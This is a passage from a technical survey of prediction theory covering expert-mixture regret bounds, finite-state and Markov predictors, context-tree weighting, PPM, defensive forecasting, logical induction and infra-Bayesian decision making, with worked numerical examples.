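With 1,000 experts and a million symbols, the algorithm's expected number of errors is at most 1,858 more than the best expert's, a difference of 0.19% of the symbols. Its expected error rate is therefore at most 10.19% if the best expert is wrong 10% of the time, but this limit rises to 45.19% if the best expert is wrong 45% of the time.

Adding experts is a natural remedy, and it hardly raises the regret. With 2³⁰ experts, about a billion, the regret bound is still only 3,224 errors in a million symbols. But as Merhav and Feder point out, the algorithm has to run every expert at every step, which takes too much computing time for a large class unless its experts have enough in common to share computation.

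When we count errors, no method can guarantee regret of a lower order than √N, as with the two constant predictors on coin tosses, and the unavoidable regret grows with the number of experts. Suppose that 1,000 experts fix their guesses for a million coin tosses in advance by tossing their own coins. Every predictor expects 500,000 errors, but the luckiest expert typically makes about 1,620 fewer. The average regret is therefore about 1,620, not far below the upper bound of 1,858. Since the best expert has no skill, a large part of the bound accounts for luck. If all the experts made identical guesses, the average regret would be zero.

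The regret bound has no √N term under log loss or squared loss. Under log loss, domination limits the regret of a mixture of 1,000 experts to about 10 bits, however long the data. Squared loss is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. For this loss, *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) derives a bound on total regret of (ln K)/2 for K experts, or about 3.5 for 1,000 experts.

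### Predictors with a fixed memory

A *finite-state predictor* has a fixed number S of internal states. Its guess depends only on its current state, which each new symbol can change. Two states are enough to predict 010101… perfectly. *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences* (Feder, Merhav and Gutman, 1992) constructs predictors that compete with all finite-state predictors at once.

Feder and colleagues begin with one-state rivals, of which there are only two, "always 0" and "always 1". The obvious method guesses whichever symbol has been more common and tosses a coin when the counts are equal. On 010101… it is wrong 75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for each rival, because it tosses a coin at every odd position and guesses 0 at every even position, where the symbol is 1. Any predictor that never randomizes is wrong on every symbol of its diagonal sequence, while one of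 the two rivals is right at least half the time. Feder and colleagues instead change the probability of guessing 1 gradually, so that it passes through 1/2 when the counts are equal. Over N symbols, their predictor makes at most √(N + 1) + 1/2 more errors than the better rival in expectation, or about 1,000 more in a million symbols.

For a known machine with more states, we can keep separate counts for each state. If we don't know the machine, there are S^(2S) possible rules for moving between states, which is already 10²⁰ for ten states. Feder and colleagues avoid this search by using *Markov predictors*, whose state is simply the last k symbols. They prove that for any sequence, the best Markov predictor of order k has an error rate at most

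√(ln S/(2(k + 1)))

above that of the best S-state machine. The gap shrinks slowly. To guarantee that it is below 0.1 for ten-state machines, k has to be 115.

Longer contexts also take more data to learn. With k = 10, there are 1,024 contexts, and learning what to guess after each can cause about 32,500 errors in a million symbols, or 3.3%. The order should therefore increase slowly as data accumulate. Feder and colleagues show that if it does, the long-run error rate is no higher than that of any finite-state predictor. A procedure based on the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm achieves this error rate efficiently. The algorithm cuts the data into phrases, each the shortest string that is not already a phrase, so 0100011011 becomes 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11. The phrases gradually get longer, which has the same effect as increasing the order.

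The comparison is only meaningful in the long run. Merhav and Feder point out that for any finite sequence, some finite-state predictor is perfect, because with enough states it can store the whole sequence. We therefore have to fix the rival predictor first and then let the data grow.

### Context-tree weighting

The useful length of a context often varies. If the last symbol was a 1, the next symbol may not depend on anything before that 1, but if it was a 0, the next symbol may also depend on the one before that 0. The contexts are then 1, 00 and 10, which form the leaves of a binary tree. *Context-tree weighting*, which Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995, mixes over every such tree up to a chosen depth D and over all possible probabilities at its leaves. *Context Tree Switching* (2011) calls this a "double mixture".

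The probabilities come from the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator. As *Adaptive Context Tree Weighting* (2012) sets it out, if a zeros and b ones have followed a context so far, the probability of another 1 is (b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1). After three 1s and no 0s, this is 7/8. Multiplying these step-by-step probabilities gives a probability P_KT(s) for all the symbols that have followed the context s. The algorithm then combines the contexts by the rule

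P(s) = ½·P_KT(s) + ½·P(0s)·P(1s),

where 0s and 1s are the context s extended one symbol further into the past. The first term treats s as a leaf, and the second splits it. At depth D there is no further splitting, so P(s) = P_KT(s). The value at the root is the mixture's probability for all the data.

Suppose D = 1 and the data are 01010101, preceded by a 1. Without context, there are four 0s and four 1s, and P_KT is 0.00107. With one symbol of context, a 0 has followed every 1 and a 1 has followed every 0, so P_KT is 0.273 for each context, and the product of the two is 0.0748. The mixture gives the data a probability of ½·0.00107 + ½·0.0748, or about 0.0379. This is a total loss of 4.7 bits, compared with 8 bits for a predictor that always gives 1/2. The tree with two contexts now has 98.6% of the weight, and the mixture gives the next symbol, a 0, a probability of 89%, whereas Laplace's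 rule never learns the pattern.

There are more than 10¹⁸⁰ trees of depth up to 10, but each new symbol changes only the 11 nodes that match the most recent symbols. *Estimating the entropy of binary time series* (2008) notes that the total time and memory therefore grow in proportion to the length of the data.

Against any tree with m contexts and any fixed probabilities at its leaves, the regret on any N symbols, with N at least m, satisfies

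regret ≤ (m/2)·log₂(N/m) + m + (2m − 1) bits.

The first two terms account for learning the m probabilities, and the last accounts for finding the tree. With 8 contexts and a million symbols, the bound is 91 bits. Not much improvement is possible, because Rissanen's lower bound, quoted in *On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models* (2011), also grows as (m/2)·log₂ N. With 1,000 contexts, the bound is about 8,000 bits, or 0.008 bits per symbol. But if the rival has one context for every ten symbols of data, the bound is 0.47 bits per symbol at any length, which is nearly half the loss of a predictor that has learned nothing.

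### A simple sequence that no finite-state predictor can learn

Joining all binary words in order of length (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on) gives 0100011011000…. The Lempel–Ziv example above was the start of this sequence. A program of a few lines can print it, and a predictor that contains that program makes no errors. Leshem gives it as a standard example of a sequence that is algorithmically simple but has the highest possible complexity for finite-state machines.

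Every string of a given length appears equally often in this sequence in the long run. Agafonov proved that if a finite-state machine picks out infinitely many positions in such a sequence, using only the symbols before each one, half of the symbols at those positions are 1s in the long run. A finite-state machine can pick out the positions where a finite-state predictor is in a given state, so every such predictor is wrong half the time in the long run, whether or not it randomizes.

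Some machines do well for a while. When a counter goes up by one, fewer than two of its bits change on average. A machine that copies the symbol from 15 places back is therefore wrong only about 13% of the time in the part of the sequence made of 15-bit words, which is 491,520 symbols long. Once the 16-bit words begin, the same machine is wrong about half the time from then on.

On this sequence, a predictor that always gives 1/2 has no per-symbol regret in the long run against any finite-state predictor. That guarantee is useless here, because a few lines of code would predict every symbol. The aggregate over a larger class, the primitive recursive predictors, has an error rate that tends to zero on this sequence because one of its experts runs that code, but the aggregate is far too slow to use.

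### When a modest class loses nothing

On many random sources, no computable predictor can beat the simple ones in the long run. A source is *stationary* if its probabilities do not change over time, and *ergodic* if, with probability 1, the frequencies along a single sequence match those probabilities. For example, repeated flips of a biased coin form a source that is both stationary and ergodic.

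Another example is a source that switches from 0 to 1 with probability 0.1 and from 1 to 0 with probability 0.4. It spends 80% of its time at 0. Always guessing 0 is wrong 20% of the time, while guessing that the last symbol will repeat is wrong 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. No predictor can do better, even if it is given both probabilities.

*Universal Coding and Prediction on Ergodic Martin-Löf Random Points* (Dębowski and Steifer, 2020) proves that one predictor reaches the lowest possible error rate on all stationary ergodic sources with finitely many symbols. The predictor uses *Prediction by Partial Matching*, or PPM, a data compression method. Their version mixes Markov predictors of every order, giving order k weight 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) and applying Laplace's rule separately to each context. After 01101101, for example, the order-2 predictor uses the symbols that followed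 the two earlier occurrences of 01. Both were 1s, so the probability of another 1 is (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 75%. The order-0 predictor uses only the total counts of 0s and 1s and gives 60%.

The theorem covers every *algorithmically random* sequence from the source, meaning one that passes every statistical test a program could run given a full description of the source. The source produces such a sequence with probability 1. On each of them, guessing the symbol to which PPM gives the highest probability achieves the lowest long-run error rate that any computable predictor can achieve, however slow. This is stronger than a guarantee that holds only with probability 1. For example, Dębowski and Steifer construct another predictor whose probabilities are right on average, with probability 1, for every stationary ergodic source, but whose guesses do badly on one particular random sequence.

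The proof first bounds PPM's log loss, then uses that bound to limit its errors. A stationary source may depend on its whole past, but Markov predictors of increasing order come arbitrarily close to it, and PPM has small regret against each of them. On a million binary symbols, its regret against the best Markov predictor of order 10 is at most about 46,700 bits, or 0.05 bits per symbol. PPM's average loss therefore approaches the lowest possible value. PPM also never gives any symbol an extremely low probability, which rules out rare but enormous losses. Its probabilities are thus close to the true ones at most steps, and its guesses are nearly as good as the best ones. The guesses don't need to be random, because this source, unlike an adversary, does not react to them.

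Leshem adds that PPM is primitive recursive and that predictors giving probabilities cannot do better either. For a computable stationary ergodic source, the best primitive recursive predictor therefore has the same long-run error rate as the best computable one. Leshem also proves results for sources that change over time. Suppose the data are a primitive recursive sequence in which random noise flips each symbol with probability ε, a fraction below 1/2. The aggregate then makes εN errors in N symbols, to within a term of order √(N log N), and no computable predictor improves on it by more than that order.

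These results concern the long run, and no rate of convergence holds for all stationary ergodic sources. Merhav and Feder state this for log loss, and *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (2009) credits a 1988 proof to Ryabko. To see why, suppose we toss a coin a million times and repeat that block of results forever, starting from a random point in it. The lowest possible long-run error rate is zero because the block repeats. But during the first million symbols, a predictor that doesn't know the block will typically be wrong about half the time. The block could be any length, so no fixed amount of data is enough for every source.

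The theorem gives no convergence rate, which is also why it does not conflict with cryptography. PPM runs in polynomial time because it only has to count substrings. A pseudorandom generator with a fixed memory eventually repeats its output, and PPM's error rate on that output falls to zero after enough repetitions, but this may take more symbols than anyone will ever see.

Even in the limit, PPM's probabilities are guaranteed to match the true ones only on average over the steps. *Weakly Convergent Nonparametric Forecasting of Stationary Time Series* (2008) reports Bailey and Ryabko's proof that no predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones step by step on every stationary ergodic source. Solomonoff's predictor converges in this stronger sense when the source is computable, but most stationary ergodic sources are not computable.

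### Passing a chosen set of tests

A forecaster can also aim to pass particular statistical tests on any data, without being compared to rivals. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer proposed a general method for this in 2005, called *defensive forecasting*. Perdomo and Recht describe it as bookkeeping because each forecast corrects past errors without any assumption about the future.

The simplest test is whether the average forecast matches the overall frequency of 1s. Let R be the number of 1s so far minus the sum of the forecasts. If the forecaster gives the next 1 a probability of 100% when R is positive and 0% otherwise, it is always forecasting that the last symbol will repeat. The sum of the forecasts then stays within 1 of the number of 1s on any data. But on 010101…, the forecaster predicts the wrong symbol with certainty every time after the first.

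Better tests fix this. Suppose the forecasts must match the frequencies separately after each 0 and after each 1. The forecaster now keeps two records and uses the one for the current context. On 010101…, again with a 1 just before the data, it makes only one error, when it first sees a 0. Whoever chose the tests, not the forecaster, supplied the information that the last symbol matters.

In general, each test multiplies the error y − p by some function of the forecast p and the circumstances, where y is the outcome, and requires the total to stay small. Let Φ(p) be the list of these functions and R the running totals of (y − p)·Φ(p). Before each outcome, the forecaster looks for a p such that

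(y − p)·⟨Φ(p), R⟩ ≤ 0 for both y = 0 and y = 1,

where ⟨Φ(p), R⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If this sum is at least 0 at p = 1, then p = 1 works. If it is at most 0 at p = 0, then p = 0 works. Otherwise it is positive at p = 0 and negative at p = 1. If the functions are continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, and a binary search finds the place. With this choice, the squared length of R grows by at most M² per step, where M is the greatest possible length of Φ(p). After T forecasts, no total exceeds M√T. With M = 1 and a million forecasts, that is an average discrepancy of at most 0.001.

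Suitable tests also guarantee low regret. For squared loss and a rival that always forecasts q,

(y − p)² − (y − q)² = −(p − q)² − 2(p − q)(y − p).

The first term on the right is never positive, and the second has a small total if the forecaster passes two tests, one on the total of y − p and one on the total of p(y − p). The regret against every constant forecast is then at most 4√T, an average of 0.004 per forecast after a million forecasts. Perdomo and Recht extend the argument to competing forecasts that use a weighted sum of other available data. They stress that the forecasts are only as good as this baseline, and nobody can guarantee in advance that the baseline will fit the data.

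### Calibration without a contradiction

Calibration resembles another set of tests, one for each possible forecast, but Oakes and Dawid showed that no forecasting system passes them all on every sequence. The method above fails here because the test functions are not continuous. The function for a forecast of 0.3, for example, equals 1 when p is exactly 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so the sum can jump from positive to negative without ever being zero.

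There are two ways around the impossibility, and each gives up something. The first is to use continuous tests, which weight nearby forecasts almost equally. Suppose an adversary makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, and the forecaster alternates between 49.9% and 50.1%. The forecaster fails a strict test, which checks each forecast value separately, because it always rains after the first forecast and never after the second. In a continuous test the wet and dry days cancel out, because it rains on half the days, as the forecasts implied. Passing continuous tests is called *smooth calibration*. Perdomo and Recht give a deterministic defensive forecaster, based on work by Vovk, whose total error on every such test grows only as √T over T forecasts, even if the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

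The second way is to randomize. The forecaster computes a smoothly calibrated forecast and rounds it at random to a nearby value on a grid. On a grid with steps of 5%, a forecast of 89% becomes 90% with probability 0.8 and 85% with probability 0.2. The adversary may know the original forecast but has to choose the outcome before the rounding, so it cannot react to the rounded forecast. The rounded forecasts are calibrated in the ordinary sense with high probability. With T forecasts and a grid of T^(1/3) values, the total error at each value is on the order of T^(2/3). For a million forecasts, that means 100 values and an error of about 10,000 at each, ignoring constant factors. The bound is therefore informative only for forecasts made on far more than 10,000 days.

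Calibrated forecasts can still be useless. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated on 010101… and also on the sequence of all binary words, although a short program predicts both perfectly. In a more extreme example from Perdomo and Recht, a forecaster has to name a temperature each day so that the actual temperature is at or below it on 90% of days. The forecaster can meet this requirement exactly, without using any weather data, by naming the highest possible temperature on nine days out of ten and an impossibly low one on the tenth.

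## What can a reasoner promise about a world it cannot simulate?

Low regret means that a reasoner predicts almost as well as its best hypothesis, which is worth little when all its hypotheses predict poorly. A reasoner with limited computing power is usually in this position because its problem is *unrealizable*, meaning that the true source of the data is not among its hypotheses.

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) points out that a problem is realizable only if the world is simpler than the forecaster, because a forecaster always takes more computing than any of its hypotheses. The real world is far more complex than any forecaster, and it may also contain the forecaster. A program that predicts share prices for an investor is part of the market it predicts, so a full simulation of that market would have to include the program.

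### When every hypothesis is wrong

Suppose a Bayesian mixture gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that a coin gives a 1 with probability 3/4 and that it gives a 1 with probability 1/4. The coin is in fact fair. Each 1 multiplies the ratio of the first weight to the second by 3, and each 0 divides it by 3. If the 1s lead by five, the odds are 243 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis. After 10,000 tosses, one symbol leads by about 80 on average, so the mixture is almost certain of a false hypothesis. The lead switches between 1s and 0s infinitely often, and the hypothesis the mixture favours switches with it. In the long run the mixture loses about 1.21 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for a predictor that always gives 1/2.

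A mixture can also settle on the less useful of two false hypotheses. Suppose again that every second symbol copies the one before it, and that the other, fresh symbols come from a process too complex to simulate, with half of them 1s. One hypothesis treats the copies as certain and gives each fresh symbol a 95% probability of being 1. The other treats every symbol as a fair coin flip. The copying hypothesis loses 0 bits on each copy and an average of 2.2 bits on each fresh symbol, while the coin hypothesis loses 2 bits on each pair. After 100 pairs, the copying hypothesis has about one part in 900,000 of the weight. From then on, the mixture gives each copy a probability of about 1/2, even though the copying hypothesis predicted every copy perfectly.

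In both examples, the mixture's total loss is within 1 bit of the better hypothesis's loss, as the regret bound requires. We could repair either mixture by adding the right hypothesis, but only if we knew what was missing. Researchers have instead tried defining a hypothesis as a trading strategy that corrects one kind of error, a recommendation with a promised reward, or a claim about only part of the data.

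### Prices for unproved sentences

A reasoner can state many mathematical facts that it has no time to work out. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Under the rules of probability, a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, and "1 + 1 = 2" implies every mathematical truth. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never computed the digit.

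*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this requirement with one that a program can meet. On each day n, the program sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in a formal language, which we read as the sentence's probability. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A *deductive process* outputs a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list could contain everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.

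The *traders* are programs that buy and sell shares at these prices. On day n, a trader must write down its orders, which may depend on the prices, in a number of steps polynomial in n. We value its holdings under every assignment of true and false that is consistent, by simple propositional logic, with the theorems published so far. A trader *exploits* the market if these values, over all days and assignments, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

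For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and the deductive process publishes the theorem on day 20. A trader that buys one share a day never risks more than $10, and after day 20 it gains 50 cents a day without limit. Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If a theorem implies that at least one of two sentences is true, and their prices are 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10.

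Self-reference requires one more restriction on traders. Consider a sentence stating that its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other price would trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each order to change continuously with the prices. As in defensive forecasting, continuity guarantees a balance point, which here is a price at which the trader neither buys nor sells.

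### How to set prices that no trader can exploit

The algorithm begins with a list that pairs every program with every polynomial time limit. A program that exceeds its limit makes no trade that day. The list includes every polynomial-time trader.

Next, for every whole number b, the algorithm makes a version of each trader with a budget of b dollars, scaling down its orders whenever they could take its total loss beyond that budget. It then combines these versions into one trader, the *trading firm*. Trader k joins on day k, and its version with budget b has weight 2^−(k+b).

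Finally, the algorithm searches for prices at which the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. At the exact solution, the firm buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only those that cost $0, so it cannot gain. Prices close enough to this solution keep the gain within the limit, and a program can find them by trying every possible set of fractions in turn.

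The firm's total gain is always less than $1. If one trader could make unlimited profits from a limited budget, the firm would make a fixed share of those profits while losing at most $2 on all the other traders combined. Its gain would then eventually exceed $1, which is impossible, so no trader on the list exploits the market.

The same proof gives a bound that holds every day. From the day it joins, trader k with a budget of b dollars has a total profit of less than

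3 · 2^(k+b) dollars.

For trader 10 with a budget of $5, this is $98,304. The constant is enormous for traders far down the list, as it is with mixtures, though weights that fall more slowly would reduce it.

### What the prices learn

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does, and it takes longer and longer to run as its input grows. Sentence n states that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2. We can write these sentences down quickly, but proving each one requires running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of sentence n on day n still tends to $1 as n grows, even if sentence n is not proved until centuries later.

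This is because a trader can buy one share whenever sentence n costs less than 90 cents on day n, hold it until the proof arrives, and then look for the next such sentence. Each completed trade earns at least 10 cents and risks at most 90 cents, so if the price were below 90 cents infinitely often, the trader would exploit the market. The argument works for any sequence of theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time. The prices also come to reflect relationships between sentences. In this example, the sum of the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" tends towards $1, even while nobody can tell which is true.

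For sequences of sentences whose truth values look random, the prices tend to the share of sentences that are true. Let sentence n state that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the digit's position grows so fast that nobody can compute the digit by day n. Suppose that whenever a polynomial-time rule picks out infinitely many of these sentences, even by using the market's prices, the share of true sentences among its picks tends to 10%. This assumption is plausible, but nobody has proved it. If it holds, the price of sentence n on day n tends to 10 cents. When someone later computes the digit, the price of that sentence moves to $0 or $1.

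The result still holds when outcomes arrive in large groups. Suppose one distant digit of π decides whether the first sentence is true, another decides the next 10 sentences together, another the next 100, and so on. The tenth digit decides a billion sentences at once, so the share of true sentences may never converge. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider only rules that pick sentences far enough apart that each outcome is known before the next pick. If no such rule can beat chance, the prices tend to 50 cents. Calibration measured in the middle of a group would still be terrible if every sentence in that group were true, because the forecasts for up to a billion true sentences would be about 50%.

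### What logical induction costs

Each sentence's price converges as the days pass, and the limiting prices strictly dominate Solomonoff's M. Each day's prices are computable, but their limits are not. No program can even compute, for every provable sentence and every level below $1, a day after which the sentence's price stays above that level. Such a program could be used to decide which sentences are provable, because a sentence without a proof has a limiting price below $1, so its price would eventually be below one of those levels after the computed day. No program can decide provability for a theory that can describe computations.

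The profit bound does not remove this difficulty. If the trader that waits for proofs is number 10 on the list and has a budget of $1, it can complete at most 61,440 trades at a gain of 10 cents each. But one trade may last for centuries, and during that time any number of later sentences can have wrong prices without this trader profiting from them.

By the same diagonal argument, a logical inductor also lies outside the class of programs it competes with. Suppose sentence n states that its own price on day n is below 50 cents. If a polynomial-time program could compute the prices, a trader could compute this price in advance and know whether the sentence was true. It would buy true sentences for less than 50 cents and sell false ones for at least 50 cents. If it waited for each proof before trading again, it would gain at least 50 cents every time at limited risk. No trader can do this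 against a logical inductor, so every logical inductor over such a theory takes more than polynomial time.

The published algorithm takes vastly more computation. If the firm trades in 100 sentences and we consider only prices in whole cents, there are about 10²⁰⁰ possible price lists, and checking a single list can mean going through 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of true and false. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account of uncertainty about logic "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They add that the algorithm cannot focus its computation on a question someone cares about, such as a particular conjecture.

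*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) criticizes the theory for giving no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do, and no useful estimates of how much computing a given task needs. Garrabrant and colleagues had already answered part of this criticism by comparing their algorithm to Solomonoff's predictor. Nobody can run that predictor, but its basic idea, rewarding experts for accuracy and penalizing them for complexity, is common in machine learning. They suggest limiting the algorithm to a narrow subject, using traders that run in constant or linear time, and searching for prices approximately. Faster traders would reduce the computation the inductor needs but would also find fewer patterns. The theorems don't show whether such a system would work well, so that would have to be tested by experiment.

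### Hypotheses that promise rewards

Accurate probabilities are not always enough to choose an action. Suppose a program must choose between a sure reward of 1/2 and an offer from someone who has read its code. The offer pays 1 if the code makes the program choose the sure reward, and 0 if it makes the program choose the offer. No deterministic program can know what both options are worth and always take the better one, because whichever option it takes, the other is worth more.

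Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid the contradiction by never asking what an untaken option would have paid. Their agent faces a sequence of choices with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it picks an option and estimates its reward. A hypothesis likewise recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two requirements:

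- In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it by following its recommendations. In these tests, its total reward must fall short of its total promises by an amount that grows without limit.

One hypothesis for the offer above always recommends the sure option and promises 1/2. This promise holds in every test, so the agent's estimate can fall below 1/2 only finitely often. The agent's average reward must then be at least 1/2 in the long run. Only the sure option can provide that, so the agent learns to take it almost always.

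The same reasoning applies to the digits of π. Suppose in round t the agent can take either a known reward or a reward equal to the binary digit of π at position 2ᵗ. If the agent's tests cannot pick out a set of these digits whose average differs from 1/2, the agent learns to choose the digit when the known reward is below 1/2 and to take the known reward when it is above 1/2.

The agent's algorithm holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore loses money and can no longer bid high. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, so it can eventually afford another test.

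### How soon the agent learns

Oesterheld and colleagues state their main guarantees only in the limit, but their proof also shows that, at every finite time, the agent's total estimates exceed its total rewards by at most the sum of the allowances given to the hypotheses so far. In their example, hypothesis i gets an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in round n. After a million rounds, the allowances add up to less than 24, so the agent's average estimate exceeds its average reward by at most 0.000024.

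Such small allowances make learning extremely slow. Suppose hypothesis 1 wins from the start by promising 0.4 and delivering it, while hypothesis 10 would reliably deliver 0.5. Hypothesis 10 cannot win until its allowances add up to 0.4, which takes about 10¹⁷ rounds. An allowance of 1/(√n·i²) per round also satisfies the conditions of the proof and shortens the wait to about 430 rounds, but it raises the limit on total overestimation after a million rounds to about 3,290, or 0.003 per round.

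We can turn this into a bound on rewards. Suppose hypothesis i keeps its promise whenever the agent tests it. Once its allowance has reached 1, it can always bid its full promise, so the agent's estimate is never lower. Over any number of rounds,

(total promised) − (total reward) ≤ (rounds until its allowance reaches 1) + (all allowances paid).

With the larger allowance, this is about 5,900 for hypothesis 10 after a million rounds, or 0.6%. The bound does not cover hypotheses whose promises hold only on average, such as one that bets on coin tosses.

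The agent needs modest computing time compared with logical induction. If every hypothesis needs at most a constant multiple of g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs on the order of g(t)·q(t), where q can grow as slowly as we like. As with mixtures that add programs slowly, the factor q(t) cannot be removed entirely. If the agent ran within a constant multiple of g(t), a hypothesis could run the agent, recommend an option the agent does not choose, and promise 1. The agent could never test this hypothesis, because testing it requires choosing the option it recommends. As long as the agent infinitely often has at least two options and estimates less than 1, it would fail the second requirement, so it must lie outside the class it competes with.

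### Why not minimize regret?

Researchers who study repeated choices usually aim for low regret against the best hypothesis. A deterministic agent has a regret of 1/2 every time it faces the adversarial offer. If it takes the sure 1/2, it misses the 1 that the offer would have paid, and if it takes the offer, it gets 0 instead of 1/2. An agent that randomizes can have low regret if the person making the offer cannot predict its random choices.

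Oesterheld and colleagues do not want rationality to depend on a source of randomness. They also show that low regret can mean low reward. In one example, an agent chooses option A with probability p. The reward for A is 1/4 + p/2, and the reward for option B is always p/4 higher. An agent that always chooses A gets 3/4 with a regret of 1/4, while one that always chooses B gets only 1/4 but has no regret. Their criterion favours always choosing A, although decision theorists disagree about problems of this kind.

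One weakness of the theory is that its agent considers only the reward for the current choice, so it ignores any harm that choice does to its later options. Another is that the criterion permits a very wide range of outcomes in games between two such agents. They can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players who each pursue their own interest normally end up worse off than if they had cooperated, but they can also converge to approximately any other outcome that gives both players more than they could secure alone. The theory also guarantees nothing about a single decision. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could tell a bounded reasoner in practice what odds to accept on one open conjecture, so they aim only for agents that learn from a long series of decisions.

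### Hypotheses about part of the data

The mixture that ignored the copied symbols failed because its copying hypothesis also had to predict the fresh ones. Kosoy allows a hypothesis to leave part of the source's behavior unspecified. An *incomplete model* is a set of probability measures, and it is true if the actual source is any member of the set. One such model contains every measure under which every second symbol copies the one before. It includes sources of any complexity, even those that contain the forecaster and react to its predictions.

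When only the next symbol matters, an existing method called *sleeping experts* handles this example. Each hypothesis makes predictions at some positions and is inactive at the others. The forecaster averages the predictions of the active hypotheses by weight. It then multiplies each active hypothesis's weight by

(probability the hypothesis gave to the actual symbol) / (probability the forecaster gave to it).

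This leaves the total weight unchanged, so no weight can rise above 1. If a hypothesis starts with weight w, the forecaster's regret against it is therefore at most log(1/w), counting only the positions where the hypothesis is active.

In the copying example, if the forecaster gives half its weight to a hypothesis that predicts only the copies and half to the fair coin, it assigns the first three copies probabilities of 3/4, 5/6 and 9/10. Its total loss on all the copies is at most 1 bit, however long the data, whereas the earlier mixture lost about 1 bit on every copy. This guarantee holds at every finite time and on any fresh symbols, and the method takes about as much computation as an ordinary mixture. By the usual diagonal argument, the forecaster still cannot be among its own hypotheses in any useful class.

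Incomplete models can be much more general. If the symbols are 0, 1, 2 and 3, a model can require the next one to be odd without specifying whether it will be 1 or 3. If there are three symbols, a model can require each to have a probability of at least 0.1, which describes any process observed through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time. Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, one forecaster converges, with probability 1, to every model on the list that is true. Its forecasts approach the set that the model allows, but they may not match the true probabilities.

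The forecasts also extend beyond the next symbol. In the copying example, the probability that a pair will match tends to 1 for pairs any fixed number of steps ahead. By contrast, regret guarantees for unrealizable problems usually cover only short-term forecasts.

The proof uses a market in which gamblers bet against the forecaster, much as traders do in logical induction. For each incomplete model, there are gamblers that would profit if the model were true and the forecasts kept violating it. A fixed-point theorem shows that some forecast always prevents the gamblers as a whole from profiting. But the theorem gives no fast way to find that forecast, and Kosoy does not give a rate of convergence or analyse how much computation the method needs.

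*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) adds a finite bound for binary data. Its incomplete models set lower and upper limits on the probability that the next symbol is a 1, and both limits may depend on the data so far. If the true source always stays within these limits, the mixture's expected total log loss is at most a constant more than that of a certain predictor that also stays within them, however long the data. This bound makes the mixture's predictions converge to the permitted range with probability 1.

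The bound requires a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle may answer at random when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. With such an oracle, a mixture can belong to the same class as its hypotheses, but no program can compute the oracle. The bound is a stronger guarantee than convergence in the limit, but it doesn't make the method more practical.

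### Making decisions with incomplete models

Kosoy and other researchers later extended incomplete models to decisions, in a theory called *infra-Bayesianism*. An infra-Bayesian agent judges each option by the lowest expected reward it could have under any of the probabilities the agent's model allows. Suppose one option pays $1 with a probability somewhere between 40% and 90%, and another pays $1 with a probability of exactly 50%. The agent takes the second, because its lowest expected reward is 50 cents, compared with 40 cents for the first.

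Some of this work gives finite-time bounds. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies repeated choices between options whose reward probabilities are only partly predictable. It proves upper bounds on the regret of an algorithm called IUCB, including a separate bound for cases where the best option beats the rest by a clear margin. It also proves lower bounds. Regret here measures how far the agent's reward falls short of the best worst-case reward under the true model.

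*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the approach to problems in which actions change the agent's situation. One kind of model there recommends a single action in each situation and predicts nothing about the other actions. For the recommended action, it gives only a minimum for the expected sum of the reward and a score for the next situation. This is close to the recommendations and promises of Oesterheld and colleagues, except that the score also accounts for later rewards.

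An agent can need little data and still need a great deal of computing time to choose its next action. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) examines this problem for repeated choices. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) provides some evidence of practical benefit, reporting that such agents do better than standard ones in the worst case.

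If the model behind a guarantee of this kind allows every possible source, the model is always true, but its worst case is usually so bad that the guarantee is worthless. A narrower model gives a stronger guarantee but is more likely to be false. All the regret guarantees for decisions also assume that the agent can recover from early mistakes. Suppose that under one hypothesis the left door leads to a good place and the right door to a bad one, that under another the doors are reversed, and that the agent can't come back through either. The agent has to choose before it has any evidence, so no policy can have low regret under both hypotheses.
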